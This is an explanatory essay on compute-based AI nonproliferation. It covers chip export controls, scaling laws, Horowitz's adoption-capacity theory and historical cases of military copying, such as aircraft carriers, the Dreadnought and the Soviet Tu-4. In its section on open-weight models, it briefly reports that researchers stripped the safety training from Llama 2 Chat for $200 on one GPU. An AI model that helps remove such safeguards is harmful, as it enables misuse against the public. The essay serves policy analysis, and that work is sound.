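# Reverse diffusion, cheap imitation and compute-based AI nonproliferation

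## What does compute-based nonproliferation assume?

Compute-based nonproliferation is the policy of limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities by controlling chips, data centres and large training runs. "Compute" means processing power. The policy takes its name and much of its reasoning from nuclear nonproliferation, which slows the spread of atomic weapons by monitoring uranium and plutonium. Supporters of the AI policy worry mainly about systems that could help someone design a pathogen or break into critical infrastructure. Parts of the policy are already law. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute.

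### Models, chips and weights

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. To train a network, the developer feeds it huge quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

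Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A popular service needs thousands because it runs many copies at once, so most of the world's AI computing goes to inference, even though one training run uses far more computing than one conversation.

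The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are built to do many calculations at once. Compute is measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

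Once training ends, the model is a file of weights. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called "open-weight". The company can't undo publication, and people who download the model may be able to remove its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

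### Why compute became the point of control

The case for watching compute starts from an empirical regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

$$L(C) = (C_0 / C)^{0.05}$$

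Here *C* is the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and *C₀* is a constant. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent, and each further reduction of that size takes another tenfold increase. The network's shape hardly affected the loss, within wide limits. Developers could therefore get a better model by buying a bigger training run, and those who could not afford one fell behind.

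There was less agreement on how to spend the compute. Kaplan's group advised putting most of any increase into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, compared with 280 billion for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla used the same compute and four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. The scaling curve still held, but a published method had produced a more capable model with the same compute, and the smaller model was also cheaper to run.

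Lower loss also does not show that a model has a dangerous skill. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that performance on particular tasks can jump in ways the curve does not predict. Test scores are better evidence. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the highest-scoring models, they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to training compute. Across all 809, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. The compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score also fell 50-fold among the major developers. Compute is therefore a good guide to who will build the best model, but a much worse guide to who can build one that is good enough for some purpose.

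Data, algorithms and talented people matter as well as compute, so importance alone would not make compute a useful lever. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute differs because a government can control it, and they name four properties that make this possible.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building, permits and a grid connection. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because chips are mass-produced and have known speeds, while nobody has a good unit for research talent. Its supply is concentrated. When Sastry's group wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for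 data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could build. Controls on data-centre AI chips need not affect ordinary computing, because by the group's estimate these chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

The same paper acknowledges that compute controls are effective when a capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using the capability requires a large data centre. All three conditions are weakening. The counterargument is that the frontier moves too, so reaching last year's level gets cheaper while reaching this year's best gets more expensive. Compute therefore stays decisive if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else. But if the danger lies in crossing a fixed threshold, such as being able to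 guide a novice through making a pathogen, every control on compute will eventually stop working. Sastry's group lean towards this second view when they suggest that compute controls may determine when and to whom a capability spreads, but not whether it spreads.

### The strategy in its supporters' strongest form

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the most developed version of compute-based nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their plan relies on deterrence against rival superpowers, so a state that bids for AI dominance should expect the others to sabotage its data centres. It reserves nonproliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Threats do not reliably restrain these actors, so the plan is to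 limit their capabilities instead.

The proposal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make, and both are physical, so inspectors can count them. The quantity of chips also affects the resulting AI, as the quantity of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. Under the plan, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence naming the recipient and would have to report resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centres and compare the chips on site with the declared stock. Timing signals between a chip and several known landmarks can locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and its firmware could shut it down if it was in the wrong country or its licence had lapsed.

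Besides controls on chips, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to guard their model weights against theft and to screen what customers do with public systems. They also want states to agree not to publish the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology.

The plan is hard to refute because it claims so little. Its aim is to give governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, and it does not promise airtight control. Nor does it involve keeping secrets from China. According to the document, security good enough to stop a superpower's spies is implausible, and attempting it would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories depend. The plan also allows for cheap weapons, since the same document urges states to secure their drone supply chains and treats mass production of drones as close to inevitable. The objections that China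 will get the models anyway, or that drones win battles, therefore do not address the core of the plan.

The uranium comparison has a weaker spot, and Sastry and colleagues, who find the analogy encouraging on the whole, point to it themselves. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the fissile material. A copied weights file is different. It lets its holder skip the training run, which was the step that needed all the chips. Nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to that. (There are smaller differences in both directions. Chips give off no radiation for a port scanner to pick up; on the other hand, some steps in making them depend on a single company, while the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.)

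Practice has also drifted from the theory, because the American chip rules target China, a great power rather than a rogue actor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who describes the rules as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". Hendrycks and colleagues also blur the distinction, since their example of smuggling is a Singapore facility that reroutes chips to China. Policies to deny chips to terrorists and policies to hold back a rival superpower use the same licences and inspectors, but they rest on different assumptions.

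### The five premises

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) gave the name "Big Compute" to the picture behind most AI governance, in which powerful models are expensive, few, closed and easy to find. Kembery contrasted it with a "Proliferation" picture, in which models are small, hidden and freely downloadable. Compute-based nonproliferation rests on five assumptions, which overlap with Big Compute but also include claims about timing and war.

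1. Dangerous capability needs much compute. This matters most for terrorist groups and small states, which can afford little. A great power has large data centres whatever the answer. There are known exceptions: AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took under 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, allowed for this by setting its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

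2. That compute can be found, counted and denied. Against a terrorist group this is plausible, since such a group can hardly put up a 25-megawatt building unnoticed, though it might rent time on someone else's. A smaller state can build the hall but has to import the chips. A great power can hide facilities, buy through third countries and, in time, make chips of its own. Supporters disagree over how easy the finding is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot undeclared data centres easily, while Sastry's group warn that some may sit underground or inside other industrial plants, and that a building seen from above does not reveal what its computers are doing. Counting is weaker still. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

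3. Leaders get each capability first and hold it long enough to prepare. "Prepare" means different things for different adversaries. Against terrorists it means vaccines, patched software and protective equipment, and the lead that counts is the one over the least capable group that might do harm. Against a rival great power it means turning the capability into military strength before the rival has it too, a much shorter race against a much faster runner.

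4. What leaders build does not leak out cheaply. Leaks can come through theft, through publication, or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Great powers are the likeliest thieves. Small groups mostly cannot steal or distil a leading model, but they do not have to if someone else publishes one. A leak to a rival state can therefore become a leak to everybody, should a laboratory there decide to release the weights. This is the premise on which the plan's neat separation of adversaries is most exposed: the terrorist's access depends on what the superpower's companies choose to do.

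5. Military advantage comes from the most capable models, not from cheap systems in quantity. This one concerns rival powers, and smaller states or armed groups that might fight a stronger army. For the narrow aim of keeping a virology model from a terrorist cell it is beside the point. For the wider aim of staying militarily ahead of China by rationing chips, it is close to indispensable.

The policy can therefore fail against one adversary and work against another. Chip controls may prevent a militia from carrying out a large training run even if they do nothing to slow China. A rule that slows China by a year would not stop a group that needs only a laptop and a downloaded file.

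### Who invents, and what copying costs

Two observations put pressure on these premises, and discussions of them often run together. They concern different things.

Reverse diffusion occurs when a weaker state invents a weapon or technique and a stronger one adopts it, as the United States did when it copied Iran's Shahed attack drone. The usual expectation is that new weapons and techniques start with the strongest states and spread outwards. In AI, the equivalent would be a laboratory with many chips adopting a method devised by a laboratory with few. The term is a descriptive label with no established author in this political sense, and it is unrelated to the reverse diffusion step in image-generating models. If such cases are common, leaders do not always get a capability first, and having the most compute is a poor guide to where the next useful weapon will come from. Reverse diffusion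 does not by itself give terrorists new capabilities, though, and it may even help strong states, which can often build the copied weapon in larger numbers than its inventor.

Cheap imitation concerns the cost of copying, regardless of who copies whom. Distillation is the clearest example in AI. Bengio and colleagues note that it cannot directly advance the frontier, because the student model needs a stronger teacher to learn from. But it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose weights are secret. Leaders may keep getting there first and still lose the benefit if followers arrive soon afterwards at a small fraction of the cost.

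Reverse diffusion and cheap imitation can each happen without the other. Suppose one country leads on every AI capability and a rival matches each within three months at a hundredth of the cost. Nothing has diffused in reverse, but compute-based nonproliferation would probably fail unless three months is enough time to prepare. Chip controls might still do some good against the rival, since even cheap copying takes some compute. Now suppose a poor state invents a drone that a rich one needs years and billions of dollars to match. This is reverse diffusion without cheap imitation, and chip controls would do little about it if building and flying the drone never took many chips.

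## What decides whether a state can adopt a military innovation?

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and a military organisation willing and able to absorb the changes it brings. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The chip controls used in compute-based nonproliferation affect only the first requirement. They can make a capability expensive or hard to buy, but they don't affect whether an air force that already has the hardware can agree on how to use it.

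The theory is about new ways of fighting rather than inventions, so a state that only owns the hardware has not yet adopted the innovation. By the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move large forces quickly. In 1940 the British and French had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as the Germans did, but they lacked blitzkrieg, the German method of using them together. Both examples come from *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018), which applies the theory to AI.

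### Money and organisation

Horowitz calls the money requirement "financial intensity". It covers all the resources a state has to gather, mainly the cost of each ship, bomb or missile. Civilian uses lower it, because firms that sell to ordinary customers pay for much of the development and spread the technology abroad. Dense railway networks were built around the world to meet demand for fast freight, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. Stealth aircraft are expensive and have no civilian market, and very few states have copied them.

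The organisational requirement is harder to define. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), describes "organisational capital" as the part of military strength that comes from doctrine, education and training rather than technology. An organisation with plenty of it can transform itself when warfare changes. He uses three indicators to assess it.

- Experimentation: how much the organisation spends on research and on trying out new methods.
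- Critical task: what the organisation thinks it is for. Trouble starts when it confuses a method with a goal. The US Army in Vietnam was so committed to overwhelming firepower that it measured success in bodies, and it struggled to take up counterinsurgency.
- Age: older organisations have more layers of command, more people who can block a change, and more careers built on the old way of fighting. A *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies explains that for national armed forces Horowitz restarts the clock after a change of regime or defeat in a major war.

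The more money or organisational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states try to adopt it. A state that tries should succeed if it has more of both than the innovation requires. Horowitz estimates the organisational requirement from the organisational capital of the first adopter. This measure is unreliable because it bases the requirement for every other state on the character of a single organisation.

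The Yale Review of International Studies also warns of circular reasoning, since it is easy to conclude that a military had the capacity to change because it did change. Horowitz recognises this danger and insists on measuring capacity just before the innovation appears. But the reviewer is right that age is an ambiguous sign of capacity, because an old organisation may be rigid or may have survived by adapting well.

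### The four combinations

Military innovations differ in how much they cost and how much reorganisation they require. The table follows Lin-Greenberg's lecture slides for *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a 2024 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Cost | Organisational change | Speed of spread | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Nobody for long; the effect on the balance of power is small | Chemical weapons |
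| High | Low | Medium | Existing powers, which can pay; the first mover's advantage is fairly short | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Challengers, at the expense of existing powers; the first mover's advantage is longer | Blitzkrieg, suicide terrorism |
| High | High | Slow | The few that manage it, for a long time | Carrier warfare |

The longer a first mover holds its monopoly, the more power it gains. Late adopters face lower barriers and may have an edge once they catch up, as Germany did when the battleship HMS Dreadnought made every country's older fleet obsolete, including Britain's.

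Comparing chips to enriched uranium puts AI in the same category as nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle to adoption is an expensive physical input and organisation matters less. Controlling the input makes sense if AI belongs in that category, but if AI is a low-cost innovation, inspectors would be guarding an input that most adopters can do without.

States that can't or don't want to adopt an innovation can try to counter it or declare themselves neutral. They can also ally with a state that has it, or against one, giving up some freedom of action instead of spending money. A government that denies a rival some technology should therefore expect the rival to look for a countermeasure or a patron, and perhaps to find one faster than it could have developed the technology itself.

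### Aircraft carriers

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best navy in the world at fighting with battleships, and its officers saw the carrier mainly as a base for spotter planes that would help the battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, used the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own, and that use transformed naval war. Britain had the technology first but did not gain the most from it, so a lead in invention does not always become a lead in power.

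Few states could follow even after the better use of carriers was obvious. Carriers are expensive, and their crews must learn to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Horowitz judged in 2018 that China, after two decades of work on carrier operations, was only beginning to do them well. Most other countries chose to counter carriers instead. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* quotes Horowitz's finding that far more of them prefer submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers of their own.

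Some of this slowness comes from a strict definition of success. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz seems to count only a full American-style carrier group, which would make France's *Charles de Gaulle* a failure. If success were measured by degree, France would come close. The Soviet failure and China's long effort to learn carrier operations are better evidence for the theory because they don't depend on how strictly success is defined.

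### Suicide bombing, and a dispute about it

Suicide bombing costs very little, with a common estimate, cited by Horowitz, of $150 for the materials. Most terrorist groups never adopted it, even after the attacks in Lebanon in the early 1980s, so cost cannot have been the only barrier. Horowitz argues that organisation held them back. Groups usually train their members to avoid capture and withstand interrogation, which is pointless for someone who will die in the attack. A group that adopts suicide bombing has to recruit differently, persuade people to kill themselves, and accept losing a member in each attack.

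Groups also learned from each other. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa, despite deep religious differences between the two groups. Hezbollah, which is based in Lebanon, was behind the best-known early bombings. The 415 Palestinians whom Israel deported to Lebanon in 1992, most of them Hamas members, apparently trained with Hezbollah too.

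Horowitz tested the argument on 233 terrorist groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Among religiously motivated groups, his model puts the probability of adopting suicide bombing at 50 to 60 per cent for the youngest, 27 per cent for those aged fifteen years and 15 per cent for those aged twenty-two. For non-religious groups, the probability never exceeds 7.5 per cent. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both well established before the 1980s, never adopted the tactic. The Palestinian group Fatah adopted it only during the Second Intifada, long after its younger rivals.

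Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and argue that it does not support adoption-capacity theory once they correct the research design. Their most damaging objection is that Horowitz calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later therefore counts as 23 years old. The statistics therefore show that groups founded more recently were more likely to use suicide attacks, and 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of those groups may have formed because they wanted to use suicide attacks.

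Gilli and Gilli also object that the test assumes every group that didn't adopt suicide attacks was unable to. They propose that groups turn to suicide attacks when their enemies are too well protected for ordinary methods. They measured protection by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups fighting more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks, and with this measure included, Horowitz's age variable was not statistically significant at the usual level in seven of nine models.

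Horowitz answered in January 2015, and *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015) quotes and rebuts him. His main defence was that a group's age matters relative to the innovation's debut, so groups founded before 1981 should be less likely to adopt it than groups founded after. He reran the statistics without the groups that had disbanded before 1987. He also pointed out that most suicide attacks hit stationary targets such as police stations, so a count of tanks is a weak measure of how hard those targets were to reach. The tank data also stopped in 2001, he noted, before the decade in which suicide attacks were most prominent.

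Gilli and Gilli have the stronger argument about age. Groups founded after 1981 could already see from others how the tactic worked, so comparing groups by founding date can't separate flexible organisations from well-informed ones. Their own explanation is less well supported. They admit that tanks are an imperfect stand-in for guarded buildings, and rely instead on the finding that about three-quarters of suicide attacks struck security or political targets, which usually have guards. They also don't reject the wider idea, since in separate work they found that organisational obstacles slowed the spread of drone warfare. The theory therefore depends on cases like the carrier, because suicide bombing supports it weakly at best.

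The objection about willingness also applies to states. The Yale Review of International Studies notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, because it wanted them badly enough. By the same reasoning, high chip prices might deter a government with a mild interest in AI much more than one that thinks its survival is at stake.

### Does a commercial technology level the field?

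In 2018 Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, calling it an "enabler" with many uses. He could not yet score it as he had scored the aircraft carrier, because no military had built a new way of fighting around it. He instead described two possible futures, with compute complicating both.

In one scenario Horowitz considered, militaries need algorithms similar to those businesses use. AI then spreads quickly, because companies sell it, rivals copy it for profit, and some developers give their tools away, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. He expected this to shrink the advantage of going first and to narrow military gaps, "not only between the United States and China but between others as well". If nobody could stay ahead in quality for long, states might compete in numbers instead, an idea he later developed under the name "precise mass".

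In the other future, the most important uses have no civilian counterpart. His main example is software that directs an entire battle at machine speed. Rivals would have to steal or reinvent such systems, so the lead would last longer and the contest would stay among the United States, China and Russia.

Compute could favour the rich in either future. More complex algorithms need more hardware to train, and if training remains too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage. This is the best reason for chip controls. Their main limitation is that a trained algorithm is software and can run on far less hardware. Horowitz made both points about narrow systems, each built for a single task. The leading models of 2026 are general, so a staff officer can use the same model as an accountant, which probably makes the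 commercial future more likely.

In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that even a thoroughly commercial technology benefits all militaries equally. They focus on what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, find uses almost everywhere, and reach their full value only when people change other things to fit them. They strengthen a military in many small ways and make factories more productive, which means more weapons, but all of this takes decades. The armed forces that benefit most are those that can draw on a broad civilian base of engineers, suppliers and infrastructure, which matters far more than owning one dynamo or inventing one clever device.

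Their evidence is the electrification of warfare. The uses that mattered were searchlights, telephones, radio and the electrical control of naval guns, rather than the invisible currents that an American magazine in 1911 imagined blowing up ammunition stores from a distance in a war in 1950. Even the leading navies adopted these uses slowly. The US Navy could have had radio from 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

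Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. Russia was capable of invention. Its navy jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But it had no leading electrical companies and few trained people outside places like the mine school. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. Russian forces also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

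Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been worse at adapting to change. To rule out these explanations, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same years but had few uses outside war. Russia came much closer to keeping up in submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines there sank fifteen over the war.

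The comparison is clever but imperfect. Russian submarines depended on German engines, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote, so a weak industrial base hurt Russia's submarine program too. They also concede that the comparison covers only one technology in two countries. AI also differs from electricity in a way they could hardly have weighed in 2023. A country short of programmers can download an AI model that writes programs, whereas dynamos could not be downloaded or used to train electricians. Such a country may therefore suffer less from its shortage than Russia did from its lack of engineers.

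Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They note some evidence that such delays have been getting shorter. They are estimating how long armed forces take to absorb the technology, so rapid progress in AI models would not refute the estimate.

### Three ways to take up an AI model

The theory's forecast depends on what "adopting AI" means. For a middle-income state with a competent army, some software companies and no leading AI laboratory, it could mean training a leading model, running a downloaded one, or reorganising part of its armed forces around one.

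Training a leading model scores high on cost, and the chips may need a foreign government's licence. It scores low on military reorganisation because engineers do the work and military commands stay as they are. This matches the nuclear row of the table, where a few rich states adopt the innovation and pull further ahead while the others look for a patron. Our middle-income state would probably rent access from an ally's company. Chip controls work best here because they act on the barrier that keeps most states out. But the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time, so a model that only a superpower can train this year moves towards the low-cost rows as it ages.

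Running a downloaded model is cheap by comparison, and it requires little organisational change if the army uses the model for work it already does. Horowitz cites Project Maven, the American programme that used algorithms to analyse drone video, as an easy case because it threatened no high-status job and left the services organised as they were. Low cost and little change put such uses in the same row as chemical weapons. The theory predicts that these uses will spread fast and give nobody a lasting advantage, and chip controls can do little about it.

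The theory is about the relative strength of militaries, so it doesn't cover every danger. A terrorist group that got useful help with a pathogen from a downloaded model could kill a great many people without shifting the balance of power.

Now suppose the state wants its air-defence force to rely on a model that combines radar tracks and assigns a weapon to each incoming drone within seconds. The model may be the cheapest part. If the radars and interceptors already exist, the added cost is low or moderate, although running many fast copies in wartime would take more chips than running a single office assistant, and a strict embargo could limit the scale. Reorganising the force is the hard part. Someone has to decide when the system may fire without human approval and which officer can overrule it. Services that guard their own radar data have to share it. The force needs operators who know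 how the software fails, and it has to promote them, perhaps ahead of officers who built their reputations in the old system.

Horowitz expected battle-management software to require this sort of change in recruitment, training and promotion, and he saw early signs of resistance in the leading military. The US Navy could have bought an armed drone based on the experimental X-47B, but it chose a drone that would refuel crewed aircraft. The air-defence case therefore belongs in the row with blitzkrieg. It should spread at a moderate pace, give the first force to reorganise a longer advantage than a downloaded model would, and threaten the established powers most. Withholding chips does little to stop a rival from reorganising more effectively.

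The two theories disagree about who would win that contest. Horowitz's favours militaries with less invested in the old methods, while Ding and Dafoe's favours those with the most civilian AI engineers to draw on. The United States has a great deal of both the engineers and the old investment. Ding and Dafoe's theory therefore makes it the favourite, while Horowitz's suggests that its old investment could hold it back, as the Royal Navy's did after 1918. China is also hard to place. Its large AI industry helps its military only if the military can use the people in it, and Ding and Dafoe cite research that found weak links between the country's military and civilian sectors in information technology.

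## How easily have followers copied leaders?

An army that is ready to reorganise around a new weapon still needs the weapon, and if nobody will sell it one, its government has to copy it. International relations scholars long treated copying as the easy part. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying used to be easy but no longer is. Compute-based nonproliferation similarly assumes that others cannot cheaply obtain what AI leaders build.

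### The case that copying is easy

Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist school of international relations, argued that competition drives states to imitate each other. No world government protects them, so states that fight with worse methods risk losing. They therefore copy the most successful states, and the major powers' weapons end up looking much alike. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, extended the theory to whole military systems by studying Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which built mass armies on European lines around 1900. None of the three was a great power, and they were copying a way of organising an army, which is supposed to be harder to copy than a machine.

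Waltz's theory explains why states try to copy, but not how much copying costs. Scholars address the cost with an idea from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote of the "advantages of backwardness". A country that industrialises late can adopt machines and methods that others have developed. By the same logic, a state that copies a weapon skips research the leader has paid for and avoids designs that failed, and it can spend the savings on improving the original. More recent writers expected globalisation to make copying even easier, since a follower can now buy commercial components, attract foreign firms and steal data over the internet.

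The advantage exists only if copying is both cheaper and faster than inventing. Gilli and Gilli complain that scholars assumed this without testing it. A lead of a few years may be worth paying for even if copying is easy, which weakens their objection that nobody would then pay to innovate. Their stronger evidence is research on companies, which sometimes fail to reproduce a product even when they have the original blueprints.

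### How complexity gets in the way

Their explanation starts with the number of parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part may interfere with any other, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts. Going from 300 parts to 300,000 raises the number of pairs from about 45,000 to about 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

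The parts must also be made more precisely than before. A stealth aircraft is shaped and coated to reflect little radar, and three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil that effect. The software has grown too, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

Engineers solve these problems by building, testing and rebuilding, and much of what they learn never gets written down. This is tacit knowledge. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing, for example, may recognise that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. The knowledge is also scattered among many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the F-35 programme could bring only a small piece of what they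 knew. Even the original maker can lose the knowledge. When the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Remaking the material took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

A follower that gets the designs still has to be able to use them. Gilli and Gilli call this ability "absorptive capacity", meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past projects that let a country turn foreign know-how into a working weapon. Horowitz's adoption capacity is about whether a military can pay for an innovation and reorganise around it. In the early twentieth century, an ordinary industrial economy supplied most of what was needed. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the field. Modern weapons need equipment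 that civilian firms don't have. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

### Germany and the Dreadnought

HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in 1906, was faster and better protected than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and by 1906 it had little more than a decade of experience building its own. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, made things worse by obstructing German research on turbines. He also feared that more expensive ships would break up the political coalition that paid for them. German naval yards had known about the idea of a battleship armed only with big guns since 1903, yet they kept producing obsolete designs until late 1905.

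Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany still caught up in three to five years. By 1910–11 its companies were building turbines that were sometimes better than British ones. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp stopped about as much as eight inches of British armour, and the German chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. Britain kept improving its fire control, the instruments for aiming at distant ships, but Germany kept pace. Britain still had more battleships at the battle of Jutland in 1916, but its fire was only slightly more accurate, with 2.45 per cent of its shells hitting their targets compared with 2.3 per cent of German ones.

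Germany copied the concept of the ship, but German firms worked out most of the components for themselves, because the navy had little access to British technical knowledge and made poor use of what it had. The case therefore shows more about how much a strong steel and chemical industry could help a latecomer than about how easily secrets spread. Germany followed quickly, but not necessarily cheaply. Gilli and Gilli don't compare what the two countries paid for their ships, and Tirpitz's worries suggest that Germany found them expensive.

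In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley raised a more serious problem with comparing battleships to stealth fighters. Dreadnought combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had even thought of Dreadnought's combination first, but built their ships more slowly. The comparison therefore mixes up the age in which a weapon appeared with the kind of invention it was. Farley suggests guided bombs and missiles as a better modern match for Dreadnought, since they also recombine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. If Farley is right, recombinations may still be quick to copy today.

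### The Soviet B-29

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber, modeled on the American B-29, is the clearest case of a state copying an object piece by piece. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War and cost about $3 billion to develop and produce, more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union asked for 120 of them as wartime aid and got none. In the second half of 1944, American crews that had been bombing Japanese targets made emergency landings in the Soviet far east. The Soviets eventually let the crews go but kept three flyable aircraft and the wreck of a fourth.

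Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that in June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's team took apart one of three B-29s, kept another as a reference and flew the third. According to CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, a report on Smithsonian Institution research, the team measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings, and 900 factories and research institutes took part. People worked twelve to fourteen hours a day, seven days a week, under threat of exile to Siberia.

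Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others. This turned out to be impossible. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so engineers had to choose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet for each part, but they still kept the aircraft within one per cent of its target weight. They used a Soviet-designed engine, which was available because Soviet industry had been building American engines under licence for years. Like the American engine, it caught fire in its early days.

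The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, less than two years after the order to copy the B-29. The Soviet air force had more than 270 by 1950, and factories built about 850 in all. By then the United States was moving on to jet bombers, and Boeing's B-47 had first flown in December 1947. The Soviet Union spent more on the Tu-4 than on any earlier aviation project, and the B-29 had likewise been the most expensive American aviation project up to its time.

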